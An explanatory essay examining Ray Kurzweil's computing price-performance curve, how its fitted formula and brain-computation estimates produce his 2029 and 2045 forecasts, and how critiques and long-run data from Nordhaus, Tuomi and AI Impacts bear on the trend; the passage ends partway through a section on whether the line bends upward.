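# Extrapolating exponential computing trends to a singularity: Kurzweil's price-performance curve and what its past stability shows

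## What is Kurzweil's price-performance curve, and what is it used to predict?

Kurzweil's price-performance curve shows how much computation a fixed sum of money has bought since the early twentieth century. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on text and speech recognition and later joined Google, has written about it for more than twenty years. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he calls it the most important trend behind technological civilization and bases two forecasts on it. He expects that by 2029 a computer will pass a demanding Turing test, in which human judges try to tell a machine from a person by text conversation alone. He also expects human and machine intelligence to merge around 2045, irreversibly transforming human life, an event he calls the "Singularity".

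Both forecasts depend on extrapolating the line on Kurzweil's chart, which has climbed through several very different generations of machine. An old problem in forecasting is how well a trend's past steadiness predicts its future, and his chart is probably the best-known case.

### What the chart plots

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the price-performance of 49 calculators and computers, from the machines of the 1890 and 1900 US censuses to personal computers. Price-performance is speed divided by price in constant dollars, plotted as the number of calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 would buy. The 2024 chart starts in 1939, with programmable computers, and runs to 2023. It shows the best price-performance achieved, in cps per 2023 dollar.

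The vertical axis of the newer chart runs from about a hundred-thousandth of a computation per second to a trillion. On an ordinary axis, everything before the last few years would lie flat along the bottom, so Kurzweil uses a logarithmic scale, on which each gridline is ten times the one below. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year rises the same distance every year on this scale, forming a straight line. The scale also makes departures from the trend look smaller. A machine twice as good as the trend value sits above the line by less than a third of the distance between gridlines.

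The steepness of such a line is easiest to express as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. In 2001 Kurzweil put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. Over a decade, those rates multiply price-performance by about 10, 32 and 1,000. Because the doubling time was shrinking, the line on the 2001 chart bent upward even on a logarithmic scale. In 2024 Kurzweil gave a doubling time of about sixteen months, or roughly a factor of 180 per decade, and described the line as roughly straight.

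### Four shapes of growth

Much of the dispute over Kurzweil's forecasts is about whether growth follows a straight line or one that bends upward. The table compares four kinds of growth, all starting at 1. The exponential doubles every year, the hyperbola reaches infinity at year 10, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 100. In the double-exponential column, the number of doublings in each two-year step doubles each time, from one to two to four.

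| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.25 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 1.7 | 14 |
| 6 | 64 | 128 | 2.5 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 32,768 | 5 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.1 billion | infinite | 91 |

Anyone with slightly noisy data from the first four years could not tell the S-curve from the exponential. The hyperbola is the slowest of the four curves for most of the decade, then passes every finite value before year 10.

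The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sorts these shapes by how the speed of growth depends on the current size, A. If A grows at a rate proportional to A, the growth is exponential. If the rate is proportional to A log A, the growth is double-exponential, which means the yearly percentage keeps rising but A stays finite on every date. If the rate is proportional to A raised to any power above one, such as A², the growth is hyperbolic, and A becomes infinite at a date one can calculate in advance. An S-curve results if the rate is kA − kA²/K, where k sets the pace and K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the second term has little effect, so the early years look exponential.

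Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. Halfway through the board, the inventor has about four billion grains, the yield of one large field. By the last square, the total is about 18 million trillion. Kurzweil thinks most people judge the future by the pace of the last few years, and so fail to anticipate the effect of later doublings.

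A pure exponential grows at the same percentage rate throughout, so no year on it stands out. On an ordinary axis it seems to run flat and then shoot up, but the apparent bend moves when the chart is redrawn with a different end date. Kurzweil's claim that the world entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s therefore doesn't describe a real feature of a pure exponential. A date such as 2045 has to come from a level of computing that Kurzweil picks out as significant.

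### Moore's law is a narrower claim

Many people know the trend in computing as Moore's law, an observation about chips. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more parts, but it also makes more chips come out faulty. The best number was then about 50 and had been doubling yearly. Moore projected 65,000 for 1975 and described the longer-term rate as "a bit more uncertain".

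According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of Moore's law, Moore drew his original line through five points. In 1975 he slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years, the form now in common use. The museum also calls the prediction self-fulfilling, since the industry's engineers came under pressure to meet it.

Price-performance can diverge from transistor counts. The number of transistors on a chip may double while the chip becomes more expensive, or while its designers find no good use for the extra transistors, and then a dollar buys less than twice the speed. Price-performance can also improve with no change in the transistors. Kurzweil mentions pipelining, in which a processor starts on one instruction before finishing the last, and caching, which keeps frequently used data close at hand. Price-performance can also be calculated for machines that contain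 no chips, so the chart can reach back to the 1890s. Kurzweil's predictions have never depended on Moore's law lasting, and in 2001 he expected it to end no later than 2019.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects growth in computing to continue beyond the chip because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In his 2001 statement, the law covers any evolutionary process, biological or technological. Each stage produces more capable methods, which people or organisms use to create the next stage, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. Kurzweil adds that as computation becomes more cost-effective, more resources go into improving it, and the growth rate itself begins to grow exponentially. He took the upward bend in the data for his 49 machines as a sign of this.

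He also puts the law into equations. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W increases at a rate proportional to V, so both grow exponentially. Now let spending on computation, N, follow an exponential of its own, and let knowledge increase in proportion to N times V. The result is double-exponential growth. (The solution Kurzweil prints has the square of time in the exponent, which is slower than that, but his equation does lead to a double exponential when solved correctly.)

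Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, criticizes Kurzweil for giving no reason why spending (N) should follow a fixed course of its own. If growing knowledge also enriched the economy and so raised N, the same equations would reach infinity at a finite date. The model shows how feedback could produce a curve like the one on the chart, but it is poor evidence that feedback did produce it, because the curve's shape depends so heavily on the assumption about spending.

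The law also has to explain how growth survives the exhaustion of any one technology. Kurzweil calls each generation of computing technology a paradigm, and he counts five:

- electromechanical calculators, as in the 1890 census;
- relay machines, which he illustrates with a British codebreaking machine of the Second World War;
- vacuum tubes, as in the computer with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election;
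- individual transistors, in the machines behind the first space launches;
- integrated circuits, the paradigm of Moore's law.

*Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) describes the long exponential as a cascade of S-curves, one for each paradigm. When a paradigm nears its limit, research money moves to possible successors, one of which is usually already in use in a niche market. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller and still maintain the vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

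For the overall curve to stay smooth, a new technology must be ready at about the time the old one levels off, and it must then improve at least as fast as the old one did. Kurzweil counts four such replacements, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the fifth.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

In 2001 Kurzweil defined the Singularity as technological change so fast and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history", and added that growth rates would remain finite. In the 2024 book he says he uses the term "as a metaphor" for a shift too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence. In mathematics, however, a singularity is a point where a formula becomes infinite. The hyperbola in the table has one at year 10, while the exponential and the double-exponential have none.

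Kurzweil has also argued against a mathematical singularity, in which growth reaches infinity. In an exchange with Vernor Vinge and Hans Moravec, which both Sandberg and Ord discuss, he favoured growth of the form A log A. He gave the example of a network, where doubling the number of users doubles the number of people served but raises the network's value to each of them only logarithmically. He found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. The fact that nothing physical grows to infinity is therefore not an objection to Kurzweil. Sandberg, who lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, finds few writers, if any, who think infinite progress is plausible, and he regrets that the word has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, AI alignment researchers now rarely use the term.

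The idea of a technological singularity is older than Kurzweil's chart. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race". The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument does not depend on a hardware curve, although he thought such a machine would more likely than not be built before 2000.

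Hardware trends became prominent in forecasts of superhuman intelligence with Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, based his forecast largely on the steady progress of computers, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec plotted the speed per $1,000 of 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. He found the same upward bend that Kurzweil reported, and expected cheap machines to match the power of a human brain in the 2020s.

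### The argument in four premises

Kurzweil does not lay out his case as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

1. The price-performance of computing has followed a stable trend, exponential or faster, for about a century.
2. The trend will therefore continue.
3. It will reach a stated level, such as the computing power of a human brain for $1,000, by a stated date.
4. Computing at that level will bring human-level AI, and after it a singularity.

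Each step needs its own support. For stability, Kurzweil points to the historical record, and in his talk *Kurzweil's Law* (2005) he extended the point to many other technologies. One of his charts, of American e-commerce revenue, showed no visible dip during the dot-com crash. His explanation was that the fate of a single project is unknowable, but the combined result of very many projects is surprisingly predictable. That would account for a smooth past, but inferring a smooth future also requires the law of accelerating returns, or some other reason to think that the causes will persist. Predicting a date requires a growth rate and an estimate of how much computation a brain performs, and an error in either changes the predicted date.

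The last premise is about intelligence, which the chart does not measure. Kurzweil concedes in the 2001 essay that sufficient hardware is a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. Software is also needed, and he expected it to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain. Someone could therefore accept that computing will stay on the trend line until 2045 and still expect no singularity. Someone could also consistently expect human-level AI within a few years for reasons unrelated to the price of computation.

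## How does the curve yield the dates 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil gets a date by finding the year when his curve crosses a chosen level of computing. He needs a formula for the curve and a reason for choosing the level. The formula comes from *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Most of the reasoning about levels comes from the book's third chapter, which doesn't always agree with the appendix.

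### From feedback to a double exponential

The appendix restates the 2001 model, in which V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W is the knowledge of how to build computers. It starts with two assumptions:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which W grows, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The solution is the exponential W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start, and V grows at the same exponential rate.

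To reproduce the upward bend in his data, Kurzweil then adds spending on computation, N, which follows an exponential of its own:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N, so it doubles whenever spending doubles. The solution is W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)), with one exponential sitting in the exponent of another. (This corrects the solution he printed in 2001.)

Only V has a data series behind it. W has no unit, so nobody can check whether computing power is proportional to it. Kurzweil calls that assumption conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. A better circuit, a better processor design and a faster algorithm each make the whole machine several times faster. But when he tries an equation in which knowledge has a multiplying effect on its own growth, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date, a result he rejects and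 the conservative assumption avoids.

The second equation is also a simplification, because it makes new knowledge depend on computing power alone. It leaves out the number of engineers, the cost of a chip factory, and any tendency for improvements to become harder to find once engineers have made the easy ones. The appendix puts N, the spending, at about a trillion dollars a year but gives no past figures from which a reader could estimate c₄.

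### The fitted formula

Kurzweil also fits a curve directly to the machines of the twentieth century, and he takes his dates from this curve:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For the year 2000, the inner power is 3.4^1, or 3.4. Multiplying by 6 gives 20.4, subtracting 11 leaves 9.4, and 10^9.4 is about 2.5 billion. The table shows the result for other years, with the doubling time the formula implies at each point.

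| Year | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2049 | 10²⁶ | 8 months |

The upward bend matters much more for the distant dates than for the near ones. If the doubling time had stayed at its value for 2000, price-performance would reach 10¹⁶ cps in 2026, only three years later than under the formula, but would not reach 10²⁶ until 2066, 17 years later. A forecast for the 2040s therefore depends heavily on the growth rate continuing to rise, and Kurzweil's evidence for this rise was the slight curvature of a line through 49 machines.

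The formula also allows a check on the spending model. In the model, the growth rate of computing rises exactly as fast as spending does. In the formula, the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, or about 1.2% a year. Both can be right only if spending on computation grew by about 1.2% a year through the century in which the computer industry began. In his third chapter, Kurzweil expects spending to rise from a little over $100 billion in 2005 to $1 trillion by 2030, or by nearly 10% a year. In the model, a century of spending growth at that pace would multiply the growth rate of computing by about 10,000. So even if the double exponential describes his data well, rising spending can't explain it in the way he proposes. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also derives a double exponential from a network effect, with no spending term, so the cause can't be inferred from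 the curve's shape alone.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil notes that his figures from 2000 onward assume the simple calculations that a neural network performs at each of its connections. He took these to be at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary processor's calculations, and estimated that a factor of 100 equals about six years of progress along the curve. Any comparison of his projection with the price of ordinary computers has to allow for this difference.

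### How much computing does a brain do?

In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Four years later he preferred to start from working imitations of particular brain regions. The aim of such a "functional simulation" is to do the same job as the region without copying every neuron. Kurzweil used three cases:

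- Hans Moravec estimated that matching the image processing of the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that part of the retina, which suggests about 10¹⁴ for the brain.
- Lloyd Watts, who builds models of human hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ cps. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the total is again about 10¹⁴.
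- A simulation at the University of Texas used 10⁸ cps to reproduce 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. At the same rate per neuron, the whole brain would need 10¹⁵.

Kurzweil took the agreement between these figures as support for the method, and raised the estimate to 10¹⁶ to be cautious. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in all three cases he scales up from a region that handles sensation or movement and assumes that the rest of the brain does a similar amount of computation per gram or per neuron. If planning or language takes far more computation per neuron than finding the edges in an image, all three figures are too low.

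He also gives a much higher number, 10¹⁹ cps, for a simulation that follows the complicated behavior of each neuron and connection. He thinks a copy of a particular person's mind might need that much detail, but that human-level intelligence in general does not. In his 2024 book he lowered the working estimate to 10¹⁴. Under the 2005 formula, $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ cps in 2017 and 10¹⁹ in 2032, so the dates implied by his estimates span 15 years.

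Researchers have no single accepted way to make such an estimate. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, later published an investigation of the same question that drew on more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

Kurzweil estimates the capacity of all human brains by multiplying 10¹⁶ cps by ten billion people, a generous round number for the population, which gives 10²⁶ cps. With these levels, the formula gives the dates in the appendix, which include neither 2029 nor 2045. A thousand dollars buys the capacity of one brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049, and one cent buys the capacity of one brain around 2037.

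### 2029 adds a decade for software

The third chapter gives a different hardware date from the appendix. Reading from his chart, Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ cps by 2025. He then brings the date forward to about 2020 for two reasons. Chips designed for one kind of calculation can be a thousand times more cost-effective than general-purpose processors, and a brain simulation would repeat the same operations very often. Programs could also use the idle time of other people's computers over the internet, which he estimates would add another factor of 100 to 1,000.

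Kurzweil writes that the software will take "about a decade longer" than the hardware, until the end of the 2020s. His *A singularity q + a* (2005) gives a rough timetable: affordable hardware by 2020, effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s, and machines that match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. His forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is based on this sequence.

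The 2029 date therefore depends less on the price curve than the curve's place in the argument suggests. The hardware could arrive several years late and still be ready before the software, but any delay in the software would push the date back. Yet Kurzweil supports the software date with much looser evidence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He points out that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never converts this progress into years or compares it with hardware progress, so it remains unclear why the software should be ready on time. Whether brain scans were the right thing to measure is a question about the fourth premise, that enough computing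 will bring human-level AI.

### The arithmetic behind 2045

For the later date, AI Impacts sets out a chain of calculations from the third chapter, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps.
2. The world will by then spend $1 trillion a year on computation, or a billion times $1,000.
3. A year's production of computers will therefore add at least 10²⁶ cps, about the capacity of all human brains.
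4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps, so a year's production will add 10³⁵.
5. That is a billion times the capacity of all human brains, a change profound enough to count as the Singularity.

The "billion" comes from the yearly budget of a trillion dollars, which is a billion times $1,000. When $1,000 buys as much computing as all human brains together, a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much. The number is not based on any finding about what a billionfold increase would do.

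AI Impacts mainly objects that Kurzweil doesn't say why the Singularity should come at a billion times human capacity and not at a thousand or a million. He rules out the early 2030s because machines will only have equalled human capacity by then, without profoundly expanding it, but he doesn't explain why the expansion becomes profound at a billion. AI Impacts allows that a billion might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened, but then 2045 would be a latest date and not a best estimate. The choice matters because, under the appendix formula with spending at $1 trillion a year, yearly production passes a thousand times human capacity in about 2034, a million times in 2042 and a billion times in 2049.

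In the 2005 questions and answers, Kurzweil describes human-level machines as only the precursor to the Singularity, which comes when machines redesign themselves too quickly for unenhanced people to follow. This definition concerns the speed of redesign, but he calculates the date from a quantity of hardware. His 2024 book keeps the date of 2045 but describes the event differently, as people merging with AI and gaining millions of times the computing power of their biological brains.

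A smaller objection from AI Impacts is that Kurzweil confuses a flow with a stock. He wants to compare all existing machine computation with all human thought, but he counts only one year's hardware production. AI Impacts expects that year's production to be close to the total stock if computers last only a few years. On Kurzweil's curve, the two would be close however long computers lasted. By 2045 price-performance would be growing about 2.7-fold a year, so with steady spending all the machines ever built would have only about 1.6 times the capacity of the latest year's production. Correcting the mistake would move the date by about half a year. AI Impacts also notes that machines can have some advantages over brains, such as accurate memory, without being better overall.

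The figures in the chain are harder to reconcile with one another. To go from 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s, price-performance would have to double about every five months, but the appendix formula gives a doubling time of eight or nine months in those years. Kurzweil can keep to roughly the formula's pace only by starting from a second figure he gives for the early 2030s, 10²⁰ cps per $1,000, which includes specialized chips and borrowed time on idle computers. Borrowing can give one buyer more computing, but it can't add to the world total, because the trillion dollars already covers the idle machines.

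Without these additions, the appendix formula puts price-performance in 2045 at about a fortieth of the level the chain requires, and reaches that level in 2049. Four years is a small discrepancy in a forecast made 40 years ahead, but it shows that 2045 is a round estimate and that Kurzweil didn't just read it off the fitted curve. He also holds spending at $1 trillion a year from 2030 to the mid-2040s, although his model of the double exponential depends on growing spending. The billionfold level would come sooner if spending kept growing.

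### How much do errors move the dates?

Kurzweil argues that even a large error in his estimate of the computation the brain requires would move the date by only a modest number of years, because price-performance grows exponentially. If the true requirement is k times higher than he thought, price-performance has to double log₂(k) more times, so the delay is log₂(k) multiplied by the doubling time. A factor of 100 takes 6.6 doublings and a factor of 1,000 takes 10. Because Kurzweil takes the doubling time to be one year and already shrinking, he puts the delay at about eight years for a thousandfold error, 15 for a millionfold error and 21 for a billionfold error.

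The logic is sound, and the formula gives numbers fairly close to his, but the delays are short only because the doubling time is short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Three years of data on one class of chip can't establish the long-term rate, and Epoch AI's range for the doubling time runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years. The estimate can still be used to test how much Kurzweil's reassurance depends on his curve.

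| Error in the brain estimate | Delay according to Kurzweil | Delay on his formula, from 2023 | Delay with a steady 1.7-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too low | about 6 years | 6 years | 11 years |
| 1,000 times too low | about 8 years | 9 years | 17 years |
| A million times too low | about 15 years | 16 years | 34 years |
| A billion times too low | about 21 years | 24 years | 51 years |

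Kurzweil's 2005 estimates were 10¹⁶ for a functional simulation and 10¹⁹ for a detailed one. At the slower doubling rate, growing from the first to the second would take 17 years, enough to move a forecast from the 2020s to the 2040s.

Errors in the growth rate are more serious because they add up over the whole projection. The formula gives 10¹⁶ cps for $1,000 in 2023, whether or not real computers had reached that level, and takes 26 more years to reach 10²⁶. From the same starting value, a constant doubling time of sixteen months, the rate Kurzweil gave in 2024, takes 44 years and reaches 10²⁶ in 2067. At 1.7 years per doubling the date is about 2079, and across Epoch AI's range it falls between 2069 and 2099. Higher spending could make up part of the difference, since the 2045 argument concerns the world's total production. Each tenfold rise in the yearly budget adds as much computation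 as 3.3 doublings, which take between five and six years at 1.7 years each.

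## Is the record as long and as smooth as the chart suggests?

Kurzweil's century-long trend and the formula he fitted to it depend on which machines he plots and what he counts as a calculation. Long series built by other researchers also show that computing became far cheaper after the Second World War, but not all of them support his account of earlier decades or his claim that growth keeps speeding up.

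### How the choice of machines shapes the line

The 2001 chart has about one machine for every two years of the twentieth century, and Kurzweil describes them only as "famous". That is a loose criterion, because a machine can become famous for its speed, its sales or its part in a war without being good value. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, the source list for the 2005 version of the chart, includes several online chronologies, a magazine article and a 1961 history of computers in the US Army's Ordnance Corps. Much more data exists. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s* (2023) uses published performance estimates for 1,306 systems from those three decades alone.

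The choice of machines matters because computers of the same period differ widely in cost per unit of speed. The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that a stock IBM supercomputer of 2002 cost about 34 times as much by this measure as a Dell personal computer of 2004. A chart that began with supercomputers and ended with home computers would show a steeper line than one that followed either kind throughout.

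Kurzweil's 2024 chart has a clearer rule, since it shows only the best price-performance achieved. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson (2009), in *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology*, similarly described the dots on an earlier version as the leaders of their day and said other products would fall below them. A line of record-holders has a definite meaning even when many ordinary machines are missing from the data. But such a line can never go down, so it can't show a period in which the typical machine became worse value. It may also be too steep. Few modern record-holders go unnoticed, but if historians know of only a few early machines, the best of those probably falls short of the best that existed, and the line starts too low.

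Errors of this kind are hard to see on the 2024 chart. Its logarithmic axis covers 17 factors of ten, so a tenfold error moves a point by about 6% of the chart's height. At Kurzweil's doubling time of sixteen months, the same error equals more than four years of progress.

The long-run average growth rate is much more certain than any claim that growth was faster in one decade than in another. In Nordhaus's data, price-performance rose about a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, or 40 doublings. A tenfold error at one end of that period would add or remove 3.3 doublings, which would change the average doubling time from 18 months to 17 or 20. A single decade has only six or seven doublings, so the same error would change its growth rate by half.

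### What counts as one calculation?

The earliest device on Kurzweil's list of paradigms is the tabulator that Herman Hollerith designed for the 1890 census. It counted the people in each category but, according to Nordhaus, could not subtract, multiply or divide. In a government test in 1889, it processed about one punched card every two seconds. To plot it on the same axis as a modern processor, someone has to decide how many counted cards are equivalent to one multiplication.

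Nordhaus's unit of computing power is a clerk with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. For machines up to about 1944, he uses the time they take to add. For the next three decades, he mainly uses formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and the length of the numbers a machine handles. For later machines, he uses benchmarks, which time a computer on a fixed set of programs. He then links these measures into one index.

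Small errors at each link could add up over a change this large, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. A colleague timed a Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this test, the computer was about 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk, close to the linked index's figure of 410 billion. But the test covers only arithmetic. On broader tasks, benchmarks can give different rates of improvement even over a short period. Nordhaus compared two of them on the same 30 personal computers, released over eleven months, and found improvement of 24% a year on one and 38% on the other.

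He thinks that any overall bias makes progress look too slow. Modern benchmarks include image recognition and particle physics simulations, which nobody could have run on a 1900 calculator at any price. If the index had measured the cost of today's tasks over the whole period, it would have fallen even faster.

### Tuomi's critique and Kurzweil's reply

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi criticized the full range of claims about regular doubling in computing, and he returned to the subject in 2003. His main points need separate answers because some apply only to Moore's law.

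Tuomi shows that transistor counts on Intel's processors grew unevenly. They doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor in the 1980s, and every 54 months across the early Pentium families. The count then jumped when Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. If counts had doubled every 18 months from 2,250 in 1971, as in the popular version of Moore's law, they would have reached about 1.5 billion by 2000. The Pentium 4 had 42 million. This is a strong case against the popular version, but Kurzweil's chart doesn't use transistor counts.

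Tuomi's point about dates does apply to Kurzweil. A chip stays on sale for about a decade while its price falls steeply, so a chartmaker can choose which year to plot. Manufacturers first sold 16-kilobit memory chips in 1976, but Tuomi suggests dating them to 1983 if the criterion is volume shipped. With a two-year doubling time, a seven-year shift makes an elevenfold difference. Tuomi notes that most graphs of Moore's law come with no explanation of how the chips were dated, and that points easily form a straight line when their dates can be moved. But the choice of dates can't produce a trillionfold rise over sixty years.

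Tuomi also argues that processing power has no single definition, so nobody can show that it grew exponentially. One early Intel processor needed about 12 clock ticks for each instruction, while processors in 2002 could carry out three or more instructions per tick. Computer makers also wrote software to do well on particular benchmarks, and testers then had to replace those benchmarks. He is right that this rules out a precise curve, but Nordhaus's arithmetic test suggests that the uncertainty is small compared with the total change.

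Tuomi's evidence on prices comes closest to Kurzweil's measure. By the early 1990s, economists' studies typically found that computer prices, adjusted for improvements in quality, fell by 20% to 30% a year. Tuomi wrongly converts this into a halving every 45 or 32 months. The correct figures are 37 months at 20% and 23 months at 30%, both still slower than the popular figure of 18 months. Later research that he cites found that desktop prices fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% from 1989 to 1994 and 41% from 1994 to 1999. At 41% a year, prices halve in about 16 months. So part of Tuomi's own evidence supports Kurzweil's claim that progress was accelerating, at least up to 1999, though another study Tuomi reviews put the fall in the late 1990s at only 17% a year.

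Nordhaus finds faster declines than most of these studies because he measures what a machine can do, while official price indexes rely on the prices of its parts. He also points out that buyers pay for much besides computation. In 2005, an $809 computer contained a $218 processor. But he estimates that removing the extras would change the long-run decline only from 45% to 48% a year. Even researchers who measure performance disagree about the speed. Another performance-based study found that desktop prices fell by 37% a year in the 1990s, while Nordhaus's series fell by 58% (both as logarithmic rates). At those rates, performance per dollar would double every 22 and 14 months, respectively.

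Muehlhauser and Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes Kurzweil's reply to Tuomi, which compared two computers he had used. The first, at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second. By the time of the exchange, he had bought one for $2,000 that ran a billion instructions per second. He wrote that if Tuomi were right, these machines "never really existed", and he accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear.

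If the MIT machine cost $4 million and Kurzweil bought the newer one in 2003, price-performance rose eight-million-fold in 36 years, doubling about every 19 months even before adjusting for inflation. That is good evidence that Kurzweil is right about the improvement being huge and rapid, but two points can't show whether the growth between them was steady, which was the question Tuomi had raised. As Muehlhauser and Rieber point out, Tuomi never said that the trend was linear. He used "exponential" in the strict sense of a constant growth rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely. Tuomi is right that the trend wasn't exponential in the strict sense. This matters for Kurzweil's forecast because he calculates its dates from a formula, which requires a growth rate closer to constant.

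### Fast growth began around 1945

Nordhaus's study covers 253 devices, from manual calculation in the nineteenth century to personal computers in 2006. His best estimate for when the growth rate changed was 1944, although the data could not clearly distinguish that year from the years around it. The table gives his estimates for each period as ordinary yearly growth and doubling times, alongside the doubling time from Kurzweil's 2005 formula at about the middle of the period.

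| Period | Growth in computation per dollar (Nordhaus) | Doubling time (Nordhaus) | Doubling time (Kurzweil's formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% a year | over a century | 4.1 years in 1900, 2.4 years by 1945 |
| 1945–1955 | 57% a year | 18 months | 27 months |
| 1955–1965 | 53% a year | 20 months | 24 months |
| 1965–1975 | 44% a year | 23 months | 21 months |
| 1975–1985 | 24% a year | 39 months | 18 months |
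| 1985–1995 | 110% a year | 11 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2006 | 84% a year | 14 months | 14 months |

The two accounts agree in the last row and differ most in the first. In Kurzweil's formula, price-performance rises about 25,000-fold between 1900 and 1945. Nordhaus estimates that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. The rate of price change he estimates for the years before 1945 is too small to distinguish from zero. He reached much the same view in an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2002).

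Some evidence from the time fits the slower account. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk using one of its adding machines could add a column of figures six times as fast as by hand. In 1946 an abacus champion beat the US Army's best calculator operator in Japan in four contests out of five.

Part of the gap comes from the formula's starting point. For 1900 it gives 10⁻⁵ cps per $1,000, or $100 million for one calculation per second. A clerk using the Burroughs machine could do roughly one addition per second, and no adding machine cost anywhere near $100 million. Kurzweil must therefore be counting something much larger than an addition as one calculation, or plotting early machines that were very poor value for simple sums. If the early points are too low, the line climbs too steeply before 1945.

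Nordhaus's early figures are weak too. He found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them, and estimates for the same machine could differ by a factor of three. Errors of that size are far too small to account for the difference between tenfold and 25,000-fold.

The break also undermines the popular claim, which Jurvetson has made, that the Depression and both world wars had no meaningful effect on the trend. The data include so few reliable machines from the 1930s that they could hardly reveal an effect of the Depression. And the largest change in Nordhaus's series came during the Second World War, when engineers developed relay computers, vacuum-tube computers and the idea of a stored program within a few years.

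After 1945, growth was fast but uneven. It slowed for three decades in a row, which Nordhaus could not explain, and then sped up sharply. Kurzweil's formula has a steadily shrinking doubling time, so it misses both changes.

### Does the line bend upward?

*A functional approach for studying technological progress*, by the MIT engineers Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, tracks functions instead of one kind of device. For information technology, the functions are storing, moving and processing information. Magee (2007) explains that the approach measures technical capability and leaves out how widely people adopt a technology. The data often reached back more than a century, and Koh and Magee took the resulting trends to be roughly exponential.

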